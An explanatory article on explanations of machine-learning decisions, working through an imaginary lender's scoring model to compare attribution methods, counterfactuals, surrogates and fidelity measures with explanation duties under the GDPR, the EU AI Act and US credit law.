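# Desirable properties of explanations of machine-learning models in technical and legal thought

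## What it means to explain a model's decision

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is information about how the model, or a decision process that uses it, reached an output, intended to help someone understand that output. Computer scientists study such explanations in a field called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Lawyers are interested in them because data-protection law in the European Union and credit law in the United States require organisations to give people some account of certain decisions about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observed that machine-learning researchers had mostly sought approximations of a model that a programmer could use for debugging, whereas scholars of law and ethics wanted to understand the model's internal logic to judge whether a decision was lawful,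 contest it, or settle who was liable for it.

Explaining a decision also differs from justifying it, which means showing that the decision was lawful and rightly made. A person can understand exactly how a model reached a refusal and still think the refusal wrong, as Ras, van Gerven and Haselager point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018).

### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

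In this setting, a model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or a category. A numerical output is called a score, and an organisation usually turns it into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. In machine learning, engineers choose the function's general form but leave some of its numbers, called parameters, unset. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a record of past cases, such as which borrowers repaid.

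Take an imaginary lender whose model has four features:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job − 5 (for certain postcodes only)

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves a loan at a score of 40 or more. An applicant earns 45, owes 6, has held her job for three years and lives in one of the penalised postcodes. Her score is 45 − 12 + 9 − 5 = 37, so the lender refuses her.

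This is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its computation. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognised three families as interpretable: linear models (weighted sums like the lender's), decision trees and sets of rules. A model from one of these families can still be too large to follow, as a tree with ten thousand branches would be, so researchers tend to use size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, as a rough measure of how hard a model is to follow. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

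*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that lenders have long used scorecards of roughly this kind and that some have more recently adopted complex models. A deep neural network passes its features through many layers of arithmetic, often with millions of parameters. Ras and colleagues note that, unlike with a decision tree, following the network's steps one by one does not reveal the reason for a particular output, because the output depends on how all the parts interact. Even an engineer who can see every parameter may not find the reason, since none of them corresponds to a rule like "three points for each year in the job". Such a model is usually called a black box. The term also covers models that their owners keep secret, which may be simple inside.

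Lundberg and Lee give the standard reason for not always building readable models, which is that complex models are often more accurate on large modern datasets. Anyone who chooses a complex model then has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while a local explanation covers one decision. The lender's formula is a global explanation because one can use it to work out the result for any applicant. The fact that this applicant fell three points short, together with the reasons she did, is a local explanation, which is usually what a refused applicant asks for.

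### What explanations look like

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, measured against a baseline, which is often the average applicant. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50, owes 5 and has five years in the job, and a fifth of applicants live in penalised postcodes. The average score is then 50 − 10 + 15 − 1 = 54. Lundberg and Lee introduced an attribution method called SHAP. For a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

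| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | 1 | −5 |
| Debt | 6 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 3 | −6 |
| Penalised postcode | 1 | 0.2 | −5 | −4 |

The contributions sum to −17, the change from 54 to 37. American guidance on credit refusals also allows comparison with an average. Shanklin and colleagues note that one acceptable method under the guidance is to select the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants.

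Attributing a score to individual features is harder when the features interact. Suppose the lender deducted the five postcode points only from people with less than four years in their job. The applicant would still score 37. Now compare her with a reference person who has five years in the job and an unpenalised postcode, and change that person's features to hers one at a time. If the postcode changes first, the score stays the same, and changing the job then lowers it by 6 + 5 = 11 points. If the job changes first, it lowers the score by 6, and the postcode then lowers it by 5. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so it attributes 8.5 points to the job and 2.5 to the postcode. Under the original formula, the same comparison attributes 6 to the job and 5 to the postcode in either order. Two models can therefore give a person the same score but different attributions, without an error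 in either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that linear models and models built from decision trees can agree in their predictions while their attributions differ, and that only the tree models introduce terms for pairs of features.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. Several counterfactuals are available for the lender's applicant. An income of 48, a debt of 4.5 or four years in the job would each have brought her to exactly 40, and another postcode would have brought her to 42. Combinations work too, such as an income of 46 with a debt of 5. Wachter and colleagues adopt a definition in which everything else stays constant and the ideal counterfactual changes the inputs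 as little as possible. Identifying the smallest change requires some way of weighing a year of employment against a thousand of debt. They leave that choice to the circumstances of the case and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single nearest one.

Attributions and counterfactuals carry different information, because an attribution measures the applicant's distance from the average applicant and a counterfactual measures her distance from the threshold. Debt has the smallest contribution in the table, yet paying off 1.5 would have been enough for approval. Bringing her debt to the average of 5 would have removed its contribution altogether, but her score would have been 39 and she would still have been refused.

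A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". One rule that fits the applicant is that the lender refuses anyone with an income below 48, debt of at least 6, at most three years in the job and a penalised postcode. This is exactly true of the formula, since nobody who meets all four conditions can reach 40, but it is rather narrow. A shorter rule, such as that the lender refuses anyone in a penalised postcode with less than four years in the job, would be easier to remember. But that rule is false, because someone who meets both conditions, earns 60 and owes 5 scores 54.

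If engineers took the short rule, added "and approves everyone else", and showed the result in place of the model, they would have a surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Nobody would bother to do this for a formula as plain as the lender's, so imagine a neural network that behaves the same way. The surrogate gives the right result for the applicant and the wrong one for the person earning 60. It also suggests that income is irrelevant, when three thousand more would have secured the loan. Guidotti and colleagues stress that the test for a surrogate is whether it agrees with the black box, which is separate from whether the black box predicts the world correctly. Surrogates can also be local. LIME, another widely known method, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs near one case and uses that model's weights as attributions.

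These forms of explanation overlap, as LIME shows, and there are others. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, also lists explanations that use concepts (visual patterns or abstract ideas) instead of raw inputs, explanations that use typical examples, and explanations in free text, including text that a language model writes after the decision.

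All of these are substitutes for the model, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points to a limit on what substitutes can do. An explanation that was perfectly true to a black box and left nothing out would simply reproduce the model, which would mean the model was never a black box. This argument applies only to explanations that are both true and complete. "An income of 48 would have brought approval" is perfectly true of the lender's model, but it is short and clear because it leaves out nearly everything else.

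### Different recipients

Whether that omission does any harm depends on who is asking. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than a hundred publications and sorted the people with an interest in explanations into five classes: users, such as loan officers, who work with a system's output; developers; affected parties, such as loan applicants; deployers, who decide to bring a system into use; and regulators. They assigned typical wants to each class. Developers want to verify that a system works as intended, affected parties want fairness, and regulators want to know whom to hold accountable. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these assignments is thin. Most of the publications merely claim that explanations serve such aims, and when a publication did not name the class concerned, they mostly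 relied on common sense. Still, the differences are easy to see in the lender's case.

The applicant may want to understand the refusal, to contest it, or to find out what would bring a different result, three aims that Wachter and colleagues distinguish. "One more year in your job" serves the last aim very well but is of little use to the lender's engineer, who needs to know whether the model has picked up something spurious. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but in fact identified wolves by the snow in the background. The engineer likewise wants to know whether the postcode penalty tracks repayment or an accident in the training data. To find out, she will read a long technical output and put up with some false leads. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe a similar contrast between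 a scientist, who can weed out false leads but does not want to miss anything, and a loan applicant, who will act on any of the features listed in the explanation and needs them all to be right.

A regulator is concerned with applicants as a group. If the penalised postcodes are home mainly to one ethnic group, an explanation of a single refusal will not show this, however accurate it is. The regulator needs the formula, or results for many people. Langer and colleagues also distinguish being able to assess whether a system is fair from the system being fair. Knowing that a postcode takes five points off a score does not by itself remove the penalty.

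A judge who reviews the refusal has a narrower question, whether this decision rested on a ground that the law allows. For her the important fact is that without the postcode penalty the applicant would have scored 42. The counterfactuals about income, debt and employment are all true, and a lender could offer any of them without mentioning the postcode. (Judges do appear in the scheme of Langer and colleagues, but among the users of systems, alongside doctors and hiring managers, and not as a court examining somebody else's decision.)

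### The properties and their names

So no single criterion will separate good explanations from bad ones for all these people. The table lists the main candidates. Completeness has two rows because the word has both an everyday and a mathematical sense.

| Property | Meaning | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The degree to which an explanation is true of the model it explains | "Four years in the job would have been enough" is true of the formula; "income is irrelevant" is false |
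| Completeness as coverage | How much of what determined the decision the explanation includes | Naming only the job leaves out three of the four features |
| Completeness as additivity | The attributions sum to the difference between the output and a baseline | −5 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 37 − 54 |
| Comprehensibility | The degree to which the intended recipient can understand the explanation | The engineer can use the formula; many applicants would prefer a sentence |
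| Contrastiveness | The explanation accounts for one outcome rather than a named alternative | Why refusal and not approval: three points short of 40 |
| Actionability | The degree to which the recipient can act on the explanation, by changing the outcome or by challenging it | Paying off 1.5 of debt changes the outcome; the postcode penalty may be open to challenge |
| Stability | Similar inputs receive similar explanations | With an income of 46, only the income contribution moves, from −5 to −4 |

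The literature also uses the words in this table with other meanings. Subhash and colleagues complain that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues report that "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" are often used interchangeably. They use "coverage" to mean that a method can produce an explanation for every input, regardless of how much any one explanation includes. They use "consistency" to mean that a method gives the same explanation when run again on the same input, while Lundberg and Lee use it for a condition on how attributions change from one model to another.

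"Completeness" is probably the term used least consistently. Some authors treat it as part of fidelity and others as a separate property, while Shanklin and colleagues found papers that use it as a synonym for faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee call the additive property "local accuracy". Agreeing on a term also doesn't settle how to measure the property. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for each of three established measures of faithfulness, there are cases where it ranks two explanations in the opposite order to the other two measures.

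This confusion could keep an applicant from getting a loan. A lender asked for a complete explanation might send her the figures −5, −2, −6 and −4 together with the average score of 54. These are complete in the additive sense, because they add up to her score of 37. But they leave out the threshold of 40, so she can't tell that she was three points short.

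## What European and American law asks an explanation to do

Whether the lender could lawfully give only those figures depends on where the applicant lives. In the European Union, her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its principal law on personal data. The newer AI Act adds a right for some decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. In the United States, she would rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed to stop lenders from discriminating. These laws demand clear language or specific reasons, but otherwise they mostly describe the explanation by what its recipient should be able to do with it.

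### The GDPR's provisions

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must still let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

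Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to learn, on request, whether the controller makes such decisions about her, and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to provide the same information without being asked. Article 12(1) requires this information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

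Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have, but the word "explanation" appears in none of these provisions. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no rights by themselves. Scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether a refused applicant could demand an explanation of her own refusal, or only a general description of the system that the controller could have written before she applied. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, largely settled the matter in the applicant's favour.

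### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The contract would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which she was not creditworthy enough. (A credit-scoring company can owe an explanation even when another company sends the refusal. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on it.)

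CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected it from revealing anything more. It had already told CK her score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further, yet the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to decide what the company should disclose.

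A statement that factors have "equal weighting" reveals little about an individual's score. Suppose a company rates a customer's age, address and time at that address from 0 to 100, and averages the three ratings. A customer with ratings of 30, 90 and 90 and another with 70, 70 and 70 both score 70. The first did badly only on age, but she can't learn this from being told that the ratings are weighted equally, because that is true of every customer.

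The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose:

- the personal data it had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

In the invented example, the first customer would receive her data, the averaging formula and her ratings of 30, 90 and 90. The intervals might show that everyone aged 18 to 25 gets a 30 for age and everyone aged 26 to 35 gets a 60. She could then recompute her score of 70 and see that it would have been 80 if she were 26.

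The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the company's account was accurate, so Dun & Bradstreet was to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. If somebody with the same data had received a very different score, the account could not be right.

The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK indicated that her credit standing was very good, whereas the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if the GDPR did not let people verify what a controller told them, any controller could provide incorrect information and the right of access would be useless. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" had to contain.

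### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice of the EU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between the Union's languages. The information must be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and important in the Spanish and Polish. The English word "meaningful" can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that the provision covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

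The Court then considered the purpose of the right of access. In general, the right lets people check that their data are correct and that the controller is processing them lawfully, so that they can demand a correction, object to the processing or claim compensation. When a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of the information is narrower. It should enable the person to express her view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows, and she cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Citing recital 71 in support, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for her.

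The explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied". In CK's case, the Court left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there had been an "actual" profiling that differed from the equally weighted score. If so, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how that profiling had produced its result. An accurate account of the equally weighted score would not be enough, because the operator had not relied on that score when it refused her.

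The Court of Justice of the EU held that a controller cannot comply merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or merely by describing every step of the process in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would therefore not have been sufficient by itself, even though the Vienna court had regarded it as the minimum. However, the Court did not prohibit controllers from including a formula, and one as short as the imaginary lender's could be a useful part of an explanation.

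The complexity of a system does not excuse a controller from explaining it. The description must still allow the person to understand which of her personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the system used them. The release has no legal force, but the addition fits the judgment, since a person could hardly understand the principles applied to her data from a list of the data alone.

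The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier. The lender's applicant, for example, might be told that an income of 48 would have led to approval.

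Sending only that sentence would be risky for the lender. The suggestion is about what a national court "could" find, and it comes directly after the requirement that the person be able to understand which data the system used. The applicant can't learn from a sentence about income that her debt, employment and postcode also counted. The lender would be safer naming all four factors and stating what change in each would have altered the result.

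The Court of Justice of the EU only partly answered the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. It pointed out that a person's right to check her data comes from a different part of Article 15, the general right of access to the data. The credit profile a company generates about her also counts as her personal data, so CK could demand to see the profile the operator had relied on. But the Court did not hold that she must receive enough information to recompute the score, so she may be unable to check for herself whether she has received the true explanation she is entitled to.

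In practice, a person seeking an explanation would need help from a data protection authority or a court. The GDPR allows the authority to obtain from a controller all the information the authority needs for its work. When a controller claims that part of an explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

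### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The provisions on which CK relied may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal (file 2025/0360) needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The Commission wanted it to say instead that controllers may make such decisions only where one of the exceptions applies. The practical difference is debatable because the exceptions would have stayed much the same, but a right puts the person in a stronger position if the meaning of an exception is in doubt. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the apparent removal of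 this change from the Council of the EU's first draft in March. The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also refers to a right.

That draft nevertheless partly keeps the Commission's approach to contracts. According to its preamble, a controller may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then automate refusals more confidently, but applicants would keep the right to contest them.

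The May draft does not amend Article 15, so the duty to explain would survive. The draft adds an exemption from the duty to inform people in advance, intended for simple relationships such as that between a craftsman and his clients. The exemption would not apply to a controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22.

A change to Article 12(5) could have a greater effect on people who want explanations. The provision already allows a controller to charge for, or refuse, a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission proposed extending this to access requests from people who abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This wording might have covered an applicant who wanted the lender's reasons in order to sue for discrimination, or a worker who wanted to know how an app had calculated his pay. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026),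 a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a trade-union institute's study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data-protection rights. The collection also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

The Council chose a narrower test. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 is that a request could count as excessive if the controller can demonstrate "an abusive intention". One example is a person who sends large numbers of nearly identical requests solely to harm the controller. A request from an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, so that she can challenge the refusal, should fall well outside this test.

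In mid-November 2026 these changes were still only proposals, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* remained the governing interpretation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its position. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament put forward on the GDPR and online-privacy parts of the package.

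### The AI Act's right to an explanation

CK's rights depended on the decision being solely automated. Suppose a loan officer at the imaginary lender reads the applicant's score of 37, looks through her file and then refuses her a loan. If the officer really exercises judgment, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and her claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) becomes much weaker.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These systems are listed in Annex III to the Act and include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.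 She can then obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The requirement to explain the system's role has no close counterpart in the GDPR provisions. The lender would have to say, for instance, whether the officer had to follow the score, used it to sort applications or treated it as one consideration among several. The main elements of the decision might include both the low score and something the officer noticed herself, such as a gap in the applicant's bank statements. Even an accurate explanation of the model alone would leave out that gap.

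Article 86 applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant whom the lender refuses through a fully automated decision would normally turn to the GDPR. It is unclear how much Article 86 might still add in such a case, because the two rights differ slightly in content. Union or national law can also create exceptions to Article 86.

It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 begins to apply. The Union adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. But Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not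 the chapter on high-risk systems, so it may instead apply from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

One could therefore argue that the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal postponed both the rules for classifying systems and the duties that follow from classification. If no system is legally high-risk yet, Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A credit applicant therefore probably can't rely on the right until December 2027, though a court might disagree.

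### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, a credit applicant is entitled to reasons for an adverse decision whether or not a machine made it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, a lender must notify an applicant when it takes "adverse action", such as refusing credit. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to do this. It must either include its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

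The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply say that it applied its internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So "your score was 37 and we require 40" would be unlawful as a complete statement of reasons, even though it includes the threshold. The official commentary also requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, which comes close to the European requirement to explain the principles actually applied.

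Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Senate committee responsible for the bill expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also wanted rejected applicants to learn why their credit was deficient, for example because they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much, and to have a chance to correct any wrong or inadequate information the lender had used. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, supports this last aim by requiring a lender that relies on a credit report to tell the applicant which agency supplied it and that she may dispute its accuracy.

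According to the official commentary, however, the lender doesn't have to describe in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The imaginary lender could therefore give its applicant the reasons "length of employment", "income" and "postcode". She would learn which factors counted against her, but not that one more year in her job would have been enough. A European court that followed the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might expect the lender to give that kind of information.

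The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

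Circular 2023-03 deals with the sample form that accompanies Regulation B, on which lenders can tick reasons such as insufficient income. The Bureau said that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the list if it doesn't reflect the actual one. If an algorithm marks an applicant down because of her profession, telling her that her income is insufficient would probably not be enough. Likewise, if the lender's postcode penalty was also a principal reason, ticking only "length of employment" would be true but incomplete.

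The circulars state how the Bureau reads existing law, and it can withdraw such guidance far more easily than it can change a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender's basic duty does not depend on these two circulars, because the Act itself requires specific reasons and Regulation B requires principal reasons. Without the circulars, a lender could more easily dispute how precise a reason must be, but it still could not answer a request for reasons by saying that its model doesn't produce any.

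### The purposes and the properties they call for

Together, these laws give a person six uses for an explanation, but they do not support all six equally. For example, helping the person change the outcome is an explicit aim of the American notice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the main aim is to let the person contest the decision, and information about what would have changed it is one way to make the decision understandable.

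| Purpose | Main legal source | Properties it calls for | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | GDPR Articles 12(1) and 15(1)(h); AI Act Article 86 | Comprehensibility, fidelity | A short letter says which four kinds of data counted and how |
| Verify the data and the lawfulness of their use | GDPR Article 15 | Fidelity, coverage | The applicant or an authority can see that the lender used her postcode |
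| Correct mistakes | GDPR right to rectification; American credit law | Fidelity, coverage | She notices that the lender recorded three years in her job when it should have been four |
| Contest the decision | GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | Fidelity, coverage, comprehensibility, actionability | She can argue that the postcode penalty is unfair and that she would have scored 42 without it |
| Change the outcome | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fidelity, contrastiveness, actionability | She learns that paying off 1.5 of debt would have been enough |
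| Expose discrimination | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fidelity, coverage, stability | A regulator can compare the reasons given to similar applicants in different postcodes |

The table omits additivity because none of these laws requires a lender to give numerical contributions. Contributions that add up to a score may help an expert check the calculation. They would not have helped CK if they had added up to the very good score that Dun & Bradstreet reported to her, because the telephone operator had refused her on the basis of a different score.

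## Fidelity to the model

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it explains. If Dun & Bradstreet explained the wrong score to CK, its explanation lacked fidelity. Fidelity is the only property that all six legal purposes call for. Researchers measure it in several ways, but an explanation can do well on any of these measures and still mislead the person who asked for it.

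### Ways of measuring fidelity

For a surrogate, the usual measure is a simple count. One runs the model and the surrogate on the same cases and works out how often they give the same result:

fidelity = cases on which surrogate and model agree ÷ all cases

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) use this ratio, which has a maximum of one, in *How should an explanation be?* If the imaginary lender replaced its formula with a neural network, and a surrogate agreed with the network on 92 of 100 applicants, the surrogate's fidelity would be 0.92.

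A surrogate can agree with the lender's network on 92 of 100 applicants and still be wrong about many of those refused. Suppose the network refuses 30 of the 100, and the surrogate's only mistakes are that it approves 8 of those 30. The surrogate is then wrong about more than a quarter of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. The lender owes each of these eight an explanation of their own refusal, so it can't answer them by citing the surrogate's overall rate of agreement.

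For one person, the ratio can only be 1 or 0, and *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way for explanations of single decisions. This is a very weak test. The earlier surrogate, based only on postcode and years in the job, gets a 1 for the refused applicant, although it wrongly suggests that her income was irrelevant. Checking whether a surrogate has the right reason as well as the right result requires looking at cases that differ slightly from hers.

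LIME does this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method and asked for "local fidelity", meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the case. LIME generates altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and looks for the simple linear model with the smallest weighted error:

error = sum over altered cases of weight × (model's output − linear model's output)²

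The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered case and the real one, so nearer cases count for more. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

An example of what can go wrong uses the version of the lender's model that deducts the five postcode points only from people with less than four years in their job. In this example, only the applicant's years in the job change.

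| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 3 (actual) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 31 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 48 |
| Best-fitting line | 30 | 34.5 | 39 | 43.5 | 48 |

If the five cases count equally, the best line adds 4.5 points for each year. This is a reasonable summary of the five scores, but in the model the fourth year adds 8 points and each of the others adds 3. An applicant who trusted the line would expect to reach 40 in under three months. If she applied again after three months, she would score 37.75, and she would have to wait the full year to reach 40. A smaller σ doesn't help much, because it only moves the slope towards 5.5.

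Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered cases and showing the estimate to the user. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) objects that LIME does not measure the fidelity of its coefficients, and that its regression can put the explained case in the wrong category. This happens in the example if the applicant earns 47 instead of 45. The model then gives her 39 and refuses her, while the line gives her 41. *GLIME* (2023) reports that most of LIME's altered cases lie far from the real one. Weighting can't fix this, because there may be hardly any near cases to weight.

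Feature attributions need a different kind of test, because a list of contributions does not by itself predict an output that can be compared with the model's. Subhash and colleagues describe two tests that remove features. The "comprehensiveness" test replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest with baseline values and measures how much the output changes. A large change is a sign that those features mattered. The "sufficiency" test keeps only those features, replaces all the others, and measures how far the output is from the original. If the distance is small, the explanation has left out little of importance.

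An explanation under the lender's original formula might name only the applicant's employment. Replacing her three years of employment with the average of five raises her score from 37 to 43, so employment did matter. Keeping the three years and making everything else average raises it to 48, 11 points above her real score, so the factors the explanation omits affected her score more than employment did.

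Both results depend on the baseline. If the lender compared her with people who had also been in their jobs for three years, replacing her value with theirs would change nothing, and employment would appear irrelevant. Removing one feature at a time can also miss interactions between features. If the lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, a man with both would still be refused after either one was removed, so neither would appear to matter. The sufficiency test does better in his case, since either fact alone is enough to reproduce the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues found that established measures ranked the same explanations in opposite orders, which is unsurprising given how much depends on the set-up.

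Some explanations are much easier to check than others. The statement "An income of 48 would have led to approval" is either true or false of the model, and the lender can find out which by running the model once with an income of 48, without averaging over other applicants.

### Accuracy and plausibility

People easily confuse fidelity with accuracy, which is agreement with the facts, such as whether the lender's borrowers repay.

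Suppose the network was right about 90 of 100 past borrowers, and the surrogate agrees with it on 92. Only two predictions are possible, so whenever the network and the surrogate disagree, one of them is right. If the network was wrong about all eight borrowers on whom they disagree, the surrogate is right about 98 people. If the network was right about all eight, the surrogate is right about only 82. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues write that a post-hoc explanation is always less accurate than its model, but the surrogate with 98 correct predictions is a counterexample. A lender with the more accurate surrogate should probably consider using it to make the decisions. But it is no better as an explanation of the network than the less accurate surrogate, because each misdescribes the network eight times.

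An explanation with perfect fidelity has to reproduce the model's mistakes. An applicant needs such an explanation if the model has made a mistake about her.

Plausibility, unlike fidelity, is agreement with what people expect. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a faithful but implausible explanation. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME then showed that in one case the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data and would have done badly elsewhere. If the explanation had highlighted theological words instead, readers would have found it more convincing and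 missed the fault.

A recipient's satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is true. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request if it came with a justification, even an empty one. It also points out that research on explanations for ordinary users had been moving towards what increases trust and persuades people, and that studies often measured whether users felt a system was transparent instead of whether it was.

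### Truthfulness in law

The legal counterpart of fidelity is truthfulness. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues list it among the five properties they derive from European law, and describe it as requiring the information to be accurate, truthful and complete. They argue that trade secrets and legitimate business interests may limit what an organisation has to reveal, but do not excuse manipulating what it does reveal.

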